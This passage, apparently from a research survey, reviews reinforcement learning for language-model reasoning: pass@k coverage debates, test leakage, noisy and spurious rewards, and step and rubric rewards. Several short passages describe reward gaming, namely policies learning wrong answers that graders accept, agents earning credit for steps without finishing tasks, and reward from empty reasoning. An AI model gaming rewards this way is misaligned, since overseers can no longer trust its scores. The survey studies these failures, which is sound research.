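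The missing information also makes it hard to say when a cold start is worthwhile. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that any amount of supervised mid-training lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's scores, and SFT did not improve the final results of Kang and colleagues' Qwen model. Perhaps Qwen's developers had already trained these models on many similar worked solutions, so more of them didn't help.

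Qwen may also have seen some of the test problems during pretraining, a concern that Kang and colleagues mention about recent models, so part of its improvement on those tests could come from recalling answers. It is unlikely to have memorized answers to the Countdown puzzles, which Gandhi and colleagues generated at random. But its pretraining data may well have included many solutions to similar puzzles, and it could have learned backtracking from those.

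## Whether training adds abilities or makes old ones reliable

In the curriculum experiments of Cai and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered the average share of problems that models could solve within 256 attempts. Other researchers have found larger drops, even in models whose single-attempt scores had risen sharply. Some conclude that the training adds no abilities and only makes existing ones more reliable. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that, if so, developers should put their effort into pretraining and data. If training does add abilities, improving exploration is worthwhile.

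The argument against new abilities has four steps:

1. A model that can solve a problem at all will solve it at least once in many attempts, so pass@k at large k measures the range of problems within its reach.
2. At large k, the base model solves as many problems as the trained model, or more.
3. The trained model therefore solves nothing that the base model could not.
4. Its higher pass@1 comes only from making existing solutions more likely.

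### The evidence for concentration

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for this view. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base models for mathematics came straight from pretraining, while the others had already gone through SFT. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

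The team also tracked one GRPO run on the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 for testing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
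| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Throughout training, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell, even on the training problems. With 128 problems per step, the run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times. Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems. The largest loss of coverage therefore came while the model was fitting a small set of problems. When the team compared six algorithms, the trained models' pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

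Two models with equal totals may solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a range of about fifty problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

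Less varied output explains only part of the difference. When the team raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model's coverage improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's. However, a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect wider coverage when training produces it.

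### Right answers from wrong reasoning

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. On a test with four options per question, such as the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond, random guessing would produce at least one right answer in 16 attempts 99% of the time. When Cheng and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, its pass@1 on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.7% to 46.0%, while its pass@16 fell from 91.1% to 84.5%. The fall probably occurred because the base model spread its answers over all the options and the trained model repeated the same wrong ones, not because the model lost scientific ability.

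AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is harder, but 1,024 random guesses would still include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the team removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Most of these rare successes seem to come from sound reasoning rather than guessing, though the AIME check covers very few problems. The programming results show the same crossover, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

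It isn't always clear what counts as sound reasoning. One solution that Yue and colleagues present as correct is for a problem about what a town's 900 residents own. After two false starts, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It also adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, and the model reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

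In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for judging a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Cheng and colleagues report that this stricter standard can change the comparison between base and trained models. It should lower the score of whichever model got more of its correct answers by guessing. A person or another model has to read each solution, so the results depend on that judge's accuracy.

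### How many attempts, and how many problems

Whether a model scores higher before or after training can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems and sampled 1,024 attempts at each test problem. CodeContests contains programming-competition problems, and BoxNet is a planning task in which the model must move colored boxes to their targets. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved before and after training.

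| Test | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 94.2 → 94.8 | 95.9 → 95.7 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 66.1 → 74.2 | 75.9 → 78.9 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 46.0 → 64.6 | 62.3 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 51.3 → 53.2 | 57.9 → 58.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 25.2 → 33.9 | 30.1 → 40.5 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

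On AIME 2024, training appears to widen coverage when measured at 256 attempts but to narrow it at 1,024. On AIME 2025, the same trained model leads at every number of attempts.

Each AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The score fell on AIME 2024 because the trained model never solved two problems that the base model had solved. In 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved one of them three times and the other once. The score rose on AIME 2025 because the trained model solved two problems that the base model had not, one 24 times and the other once. In both years, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large half the time.

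In another run, Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training and tested it on CodeContests, whose 377 problems allow a firmer conclusion. Pass@1 rose to 31.6%, but the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell from 238 to 228. The trained model solved 12 new problems but failed on 22 that it had solved before training.

Some of those changes may be due to chance, but others are too large for that. The base model solved one of the lost problems in 375 of its 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first. After training, every program the model wrote for that problem ran too slowly. On one of the gained problems, successes rose from none to 74. The trained model therefore solves some problems that the base model doesn't, at least within 1,024 attempts, and a small change in total coverage can hide substantial gains and losses.

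### When an ability counts as existing

A language model gives every finite response some probability, so it could in principle produce any solution even before training. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would form a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but their claim is about realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

That makes the claim testable, but the answer then depends on how many attempts are allowed. A model with a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 1% chance of solving a problem within 1,024 attempts and needs about 69,000 for an even chance. If training raised its pass rate to 50%, two researchers who agreed about everything the model does could still disagree about whether it had gained a new ability or become 50,000 times more likely to use an old one.

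Some measured changes are of this kind. Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, on the same mathematics problems. In one BoxNet problem, the model has to move a blue box to a neighboring square before delivering it. Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before this training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Its earlier pass rate was probably below 0.29%, so training probably made success at least 250 times as likely.

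Across BoxNet as a whole, Gemma became less reliable but solved more problems. Its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, while the number of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 16 to 30 out of 100. It made 2,819 fewer correct attempts on problems it could already solve and gained 1,011 on the 14 new ones. If training only made existing abilities more reliable, pass@1 should have risen and the number of problems solved should not have.

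Cheng and colleagues also looked directly for new strategies. For each of 240 questions, a language model classified the strategies in 16 responses from Qwen before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Even so, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a binary search. Sixteen responses are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples.

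Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a clear case of training making an old ability reliable. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most likely next token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the earlier model, it solved all 29 at least once, and an average of 23.5% of attempts were correct.

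The way the problems were selected made this result likely. A model that succeeds 23.5% of the time fails a single attempt about three times in four, so one wrong response is weak evidence that it could not solve a problem. To find new abilities, researchers need problems that the base model fails many times in a row, as on BoxNet.

In the same study, much of the early improvement came from better answer formatting. Du and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Short reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features for arithmetic operators, step breaks and the markers around mathematical expressions. It raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked from 5.0% to 17.5%, while strengthening the same features directly in the model without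 this training raised it to 19.2%. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, but it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when the team continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped.

### A few decisions in each solution

Yue and colleagues also argue for concentration on the grounds that the trained model's solutions are already likely under the base model. They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token on average. They used 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems, and the trained model's responses looked like ones the base model would tend to write.

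Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so it can hide a few unlikely tokens that a solution depends on. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives five of them a probability of 1% each instead of nearly 100%. This raises the solution's perplexity by only about 2%, but the chance of making all five choices is one in ten billion. The chance of success could be much higher, because other wordings might lead to the same answer, but low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the base model will find such a solution in a realistic number of attempts.

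Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much of the gain from RL depends on a few token choices. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write solutions, but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training.

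| How the solution was written | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| As above, with the base model's own preferred token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's preferred token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Starting with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced about a third of the gain. Most of the rest came from later choices. In successful solutions to problems the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered pass@1 to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on which words are changed and where.

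The team also tested concentration without training. They sampled responses from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which strongly favors responses that were already likely. On MATH500, this raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On AIME, it did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. Concentrating probability on the base model's likely responses therefore doesn't reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments, too, concentration explained only part of the change.

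Within 256 attempts, the base model with the borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model alone and 61.4% for the trained model. Comparing only the last two scores, as in the original argument, would suggest that training had added nothing. The lead with borrowed tokens was statistically clear over the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points) but not quite clear over the base model alone (−0.3 to 10.7). Choosing either the base or the trained model for each whole attempt, in proportions set to give the same pass@1, solved only 61.5%.

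So the trained model's choices are more useful than its own coverage suggests, possibly because it lost variety elsewhere. Its 16 responses to a problem had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the combination. This loss of variety may have roughly cancelled out the benefit of the useful changes in its pass@256. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the base model could never have written, and they haven't shown that the lost variety caused the difference in coverage.

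### Longer training and combined skills

Yue and colleagues' longest reported GRPO run lasted 450 steps. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and reported wider coverage. They also found that large gains generally appear where the base model solves few problems to begin with, and Cheng and colleagues agree.

A separate NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), gives an example of prolonged training. The company started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions. It trained the model on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 hours of GPU time. When progress stalled or scores fell, it replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the policy. Pass@1 rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on the logic puzzles. These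 are single-attempt scores, so they don't measure coverage.

Besides being longer, the recipe differs from Yue and colleagues' run in using many more tasks, a different starting model and a small penalty for moving away from the reference copy. NVIDIA found that this penalty kept training stable and the policy's outputs varied. Yue and colleagues tried a penalty ten times as strong, without describing any resets, and found similar pass@1 but much lower pass@128. Long training isn't always needed to widen coverage, since Cheng and colleagues widened Qwen's coverage of BoxNet with 200 steps on mathematics alone.

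Experimenters can also design tasks so that they know which skills the model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, conclude that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Suppose a model applies each of two functions correctly 90% of the time. If it also knew how to combine them, it should get the combination right about 81% of the time. If it almost never does, it lacks the skill of combining them. Training that teaches this skill lets the model do a task it could rarely do before, but the new ability still depends on the two old ones. In the arithmetic experiments with models trained from scratch, practice likewise improved pass@128 on problems longer than any in the training data.

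General training doesn't reliably teach a model the algorithm that a particular task needs. *DELTA-Code* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies how models acquire and transfer new programming algorithms. Cheng and colleagues tested their own models on one of its simulation tasks, which the models had not trained on. Qwen passed 11.4% of the tests before training, 11.2% after training on mathematics, and 11.4% after training on mathematics and programming. Gemma improved from 9.6% to 13.9% after training on mathematics alone.

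### Agents that search for information

In tasks with tools, success depends on the number of actions allowed per attempt as well as the number of attempts. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up the director and then search for that person. An agent allowed only one search per attempt cannot do this in any number of attempts, unless it already knows part of the answer. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with at most T rounds of interaction each.

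Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had SFT, was trained with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of documents. It was then tested on 100 problems of each of three kinds, with 64 attempts per problem. The model had up to five rounds for each search question and no tools for the mathematics problems.

| Problems | Solved before training | Solved after training | Gained | Lost |
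|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning widens an agent's abilities when it has to chain searches together, but their results support this only weakly. If each changed problem were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The independent searches show the same gains and losses, so chaining may not be the cause. The training included no mathematics, so the mathematics result doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails to widen mathematical ability.

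The comparison with SFT is stronger. The team fine-tuned the same starting model on one worked search for each of the same 200 questions. On the chained searches, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the fine-tuned model missed, while the fine-tuned model solved one that the other missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The fine-tuned model also tried fewer different sequences of searches. In 64 attempts, it used 14.7 per question, compared with 40.1 for the starting model and 45.5 for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

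*KARL* (2026) reports a larger improvement. Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to search collections of documents. One version learned to write reports from biomedical abstracts, and its average score rose from 66.0 to 85.0 over three rounds of training. Its score on one attempt then matched the base model's best of 8 attempts, and its best of 2 beat the base model's best of 16.

Because each report earns partial credit for the points it covers, a higher best score may reflect fuller reports on the same questions rather than an ability to solve problems that the base model cannot. Sixteen attempts are also few for testing this. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' tests on AIME problems, the trained model kept its lead of 8 to 10 points up to 64 attempts and lost it only at 256.

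*KARL* includes a second test with a version trained to identify a person or thing from several clues. Of the questions the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once in 16 attempts. Databricks had removed those questions from training, so the model wasn't just remembering answers. But the base model might also have solved some of them with 16 more attempts. If its pass rate on each question was 3%, it would solve 39% of them at least once. A second set of attempts from the base model would show how much of the change came from training.

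### Why the studies disagree

The base model's coverage explains part of the disagreement. With 1,024 attempts per problem, Qwen already solved 97.8% of MATH500, so training could add almost nothing and could easily lose a few problems. It solved only 34% of BoxNet, so training could add much more there. This fits Cheng and colleagues' theorem, in which whether coverage rises or falls depends partly on how many problems the base model rarely solves.

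The results also depend on the kind of task. When answers are easy to guess, the model with more varied answers has an advantage at large k. Training on one task can also weaken a method that another task needs, as may have happened with the programs that became too slow. Longer training can help or harm, depending on what the model does in the extra time. Du and colleagues' model learned formatting first and improved its reasoning later, while Yue and colleagues' model practiced the same 2,000 problems and lost coverage.

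Interaction makes it harder to separate reliability from new ability. In the 20-decision software repair from the theory section, an agent that gets each decision right 70% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. At 90% per decision, at least one success is almost certain. The agent has learned no new kind of decision, yet the improvement would look like a new ability if measured by pass@k on the whole task, and like greater reliability if measured by pass rates on the separate decisions.

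*KARL* shows how researchers can look inside such a gain. When the record of a search grows too long, the model summarizes it and continues, and Databricks trained this step along with the searching. The company then combined the base and trained versions, using one to search and the other to summarize:

| Model that searches | Base model summarizes | Trained model summarizes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 54% |
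| Trained model | 46% | 57% |

Training the search alone added 2 points, while training the summaries alone added 10. Most of the improvement came from keeping the right information during a long search, a skill that hardly matters when a model answers a mathematics problem in one response.

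## Experiments that change the reward

The experiments described so far changed the model, its earlier training or the number of attempts, and left the grader's scoring unchanged. Other researchers keep the model and the tasks fixed and change the score. They add errors to it, replace it with coin tosses, spread it over intermediate steps, or create a score for tasks that no program can check.

### Graders that make mistakes

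A grader makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong attempt and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. Programs that match answers mostly make false negatives. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, usually because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Language models used as graders tend to make false positives. In a test by Cai, Wang and colleagues on MATH500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

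In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the effect of random errors depends on $J = a - b$, where $a$ is the share of correct attempts that the grader accepts and $b$ is the share of wrong ones. At a pass rate of $p$, the mean reward is

$$q = pa + (1-p)b = b + Jp$$

The average reward for a correct attempt is then $a - q = J(1-p)$ above the mean, and the average for a wrong attempt is $Jp$ below it. Training therefore favors correct attempts when $J$ is positive, wrong attempts when $J$ is negative, and neither when $J$ is zero.

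With a pass rate of 25% and a grader that accepts 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.5 and the mean reward is 0.425. On average, correct attempts earn 0.375 above the mean and wrong ones 0.125 below it. With a perfect grader, the differences would be 0.75 and 0.25. The grader's errors halve the differences but don't change their signs, and Rad and colleagues estimate that such a run needs about twice as many steps. If the grader accepted 30% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones, $J$ would be −0.2. Correct attempts would then earn 0.15 below the mean on average, and training would make them rarer. For the two real graders on MATH500, $J$ is about 0.90 and 0.50.

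GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes false positives more harmful when successes are rare. At a pass rate of 1% and with groups of 16, rejecting half of the correct attempts cuts the push toward correct attempts to about half. Accepting half of the wrong attempts cuts it to about a quarter, although $J$ is 0.5 in both cases. These false positives put rewarded mistakes in nearly every group, so a lone correct attempt no longer gets an unusually large advantage.

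Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipped some of the rewards at random. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. At a $J$ of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect grader. In theory, longer training would close these gaps. Gupta and Joshi note that this no longer holds when training includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, because the point where training settles then depends on $J$.

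*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 25 combinations of the two error rates, each ranging from 5% to 50%. The best test reward during training was at least 0.84 in 23 of them. The lowest, 0.781, came when both rates were 50% and $J$ was zero. In most pairs of settings with the two rates swapped, the one with more false positives did slightly worse. However, nearly every setting had only one run, and the paper warns against inferring a general rule from these results.

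$J$ also doesn't predict how much noise a particular model can tolerate. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, close to the 75.9% it reached without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, where $J$ is 0.4.

Real graders seldom err at random, and a policy can learn to produce a kind of wrong answer that they always accept. Persistent errors can matter even if the policy doesn't learn to do this. Yan and colleagues found that training with judges that were 81% accurate or less lowered a model's score below where it started, while training with judges that were 92% accurate or more raised it. If an 81% judge were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, its $J$ would be about 0.6, and random errors at that rate should only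 have slowed learning.

Some persistent reward errors are harmless. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accept certain wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on these tests with training on repaired ones. The original tests raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.2 points between the two models. The amount of wrongly rewarded code stayed flat during training, so the model wasn't learning to exploit the faulty tests.

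### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a reward decided by a coin toss can raise a model's mathematics score almost as much as a correct reward, even though its $J$ is zero and it should therefore teach nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps with each of five rewards. All the runs used problems from the same collection, but the run that rewarded wrong answers used only those on which the model's most common answer was wrong. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

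| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had been the model's most common one | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a chance of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers gave an even stranger result than rewarding by coin toss. Correct attempts never received a reward, so $J$ was negative, yet the score rose by 24 points.

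The same training gave different results on eight other models. Two general Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which helped less consistently. Four Llama 3 models and two versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or got worse with random and wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models, even Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed by only −0.4 to +4.5 points when trained without correct rewards.

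Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points with no training, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 8.2%.

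The habit of writing Python explains only part of the gains. When solutions containing Python could no longer earn a reward, rewarding boxed answers stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers raised the MATH500 score as much as before. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also strengthened other useful habits, such as not repeating text.

Random rewards should have zero effect on average, so it isn't obvious how they strengthen any habit. In their revised paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping, which took effect once a token's probability had grown by 20%. A token at 50% can rise to 60% before reaching that limit, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping could therefore favor what the model already tends to write. When they disabled clipping, their main runs didn't reproduce the steady increase, though results varied widely between random seeds.

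Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) repeated the test on the same model and got the opposite result. Scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its correction was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. In their runs, clipping mainly made the model's output less varied, which did not reliably improve accuracy.

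They propose that a stronger model benefits because random rewards mislabel fewer of its attempts. If $n$ of 16 attempts are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of those correct attempts by $n(16-n)/16$ on average. The loss is 4 when half the attempts are correct and 1.75 when either 2 or 14 are. This average loss equals the total advantage the correct attempts would get from a perfect grader. The formula therefore helps explain why scores fluctuate most around 50% accuracy, but not why they rise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on R1's solutions supports their view, rising from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 with random rewards. However, Chen, Li and colleagues say that the models used to make it had also seen MATH500 problems, so its improvement is weaker evidence against leaked test problems as the explanation.

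Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for leakage in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model did this for any problem in LiveMathBench, a test from May 2025. When the team trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. They also found that Qwen's standard chat format had lowered its starting score on MATH500, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format.

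Leakage can't be the whole explanation either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Both learned from the same stored attempts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each source of attempts.

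| Copy that wrote the attempts | Copy that learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Accuracy after the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretrained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-trained | Pretrained | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-trained copy gained more from either set of attempts, so the difference must come from something in the learner, not from the quality of the attempts. In another experiment, a later mid-trained copy improved in some runs even when random tokens replaced the questions, as long as the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained. Its best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

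The best runs with random rewards overstate the effect, because selecting runs by accuracy reintroduces information about which answers are correct. The averages still show that a model can have mathematical ability that almost any update in the right region may bring out. Earlier checkpoints of OLMo 2 improved only with correct rewards, and the earliest hardly improved. This fits the experiments in which mid-training prepared Llama for reinforcement learning.

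A gain on a single model family is therefore weak evidence for a new reward. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards added 29 points, less than 8 points more than rewards assigned by coin toss, so a new reward that adds 20 points may carry no information about correctness. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards the majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both improved Qwen models but mostly failed to improve the others. A convincing study needs a random-reward control, a second model family and test problems newer than the models. Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments come closer to this standard because they compared Qwen with Llama on randomly generated puzzles.

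### Rewards for the result and for the steps

A reward based only on the final result penalizes correct steps in a failed solution. Step rewards are meant to correct this by scoring each step, either with a mechanical check or with a process reward model, which is trained on examples of scored steps.

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on two single-turn medical tasks: judging whether flaws in a clinical trial are likely to have biased its results, and answering multiple-choice medical questions. All the models in the table start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the team's own runs used no further SFT. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

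| Reward | Trial bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.0 | 60.0 |
| Final result | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| Learned step scores, without the final result | 54.7 | no usable answers |
| Mechanical checks of the steps | 60.8 | no checks available |
| Final result first, then learned step scores | 59.5 | 65.2 |

Checking the steps scored 3.1 points higher than checking only the result. But that model came from the team's earlier work, and the same step checks reached only 51.6% with a different algorithm, DAPO. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered more than the choice of reward. Rewarding learned step scores alone did worse than rewarding the final result, but the scores helped when correctness took priority.

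The combined method, G3PO, ranks the attempts in a group by correctness and uses the step scores only to order attempts with the same result. It then spaces the advantages evenly from +2 to −2. In a group of six with three correct attempts, the correct ones get 2, 1.2 and 0.4, and the wrong ones get −0.4, −1.2 and −2. A wrong solution with the best step score therefore gets −0.4, whereas ranking by step scores alone would give it +2. Unlike ordinary GRPO, G3PO also produces a signal when every attempt in a group fails.

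The possible benefit is larger in interactive tasks. In the 20-decision software repair, when the agent got each decision right 70% of the time, rewarding only the finished repair gave a signal in about one in 80 groups. If a program could check the first decision separately, 99.7% of groups would give a signal about it. But few repairs have steps that can be checked this easily. A step can look wrong and still reveal the cause of a bug, and an agent can collect credit for steps without finishing the job. Partial credit can have this weakness even in a single response. In the work of Agashe and colleagues, for example, GRPO produced valid but incomplete programs in Q.

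There is still little evidence from trained agents for this argument. Gupta and Joshi found audits of agents' graders but no study, as of September 2026, that measured how a grader's errors affect an agent's training. A direct test of step rewards would train two copies of an agent from the same cold start, rewarding one for verified steps and the other for finished repairs, and then compare how many repairs each finishes.

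### Tasks without a mechanical check

No program can check whether medical advice is sound or an essay is good. One substitute for such a program is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model applies to each response. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first and last gets a reward of 4/6, or 0.67.

The quality of the rubric matters as well as the quality of the judge, because better judging can't make up for a rubric that leaves out what makes a response good. Gupta and Joshi report that rubrics written with the help of reference answers led to a score of 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. In another study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found that a weak judge became less reliable as training went on. The share of newly credited criteria that it got wrong rose from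 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges that did not see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts.

If the training data includes a reference answer, the reward can be the probability that the model assigns to that answer after writing its own reasoning. If only one wording is acceptable, this probability equals the average reward from exact matching over many answers sampled after the same reasoning. It also gives partial credit for reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely, even if the model would still usually answer wrongly.

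*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining the probabilities of a reference answer's tokens into a reward. The choice matters because a long answer contains many easy tokens. Suppose an answer has four tokens, three of which the model predicts with 99% probability and one with 1%, and useful reasoning raises the last to 50%. The ordinary average rises only from 0.75 to 0.87, while the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product, rises from 0.31 to 0.83. With the ordinary average, the model could get most of the reward with empty reasoning, and training sometimes collapsed in this way. The paper's own versions use the geometric mean or give extra weight to difficult tokens, and they reward only reasoning that improves on no reasoning. On Llama and Mistral models, these versions outperformed both SFT on the same 200,000 question-and-answer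 pairs and three earlier methods that also needed no grader.

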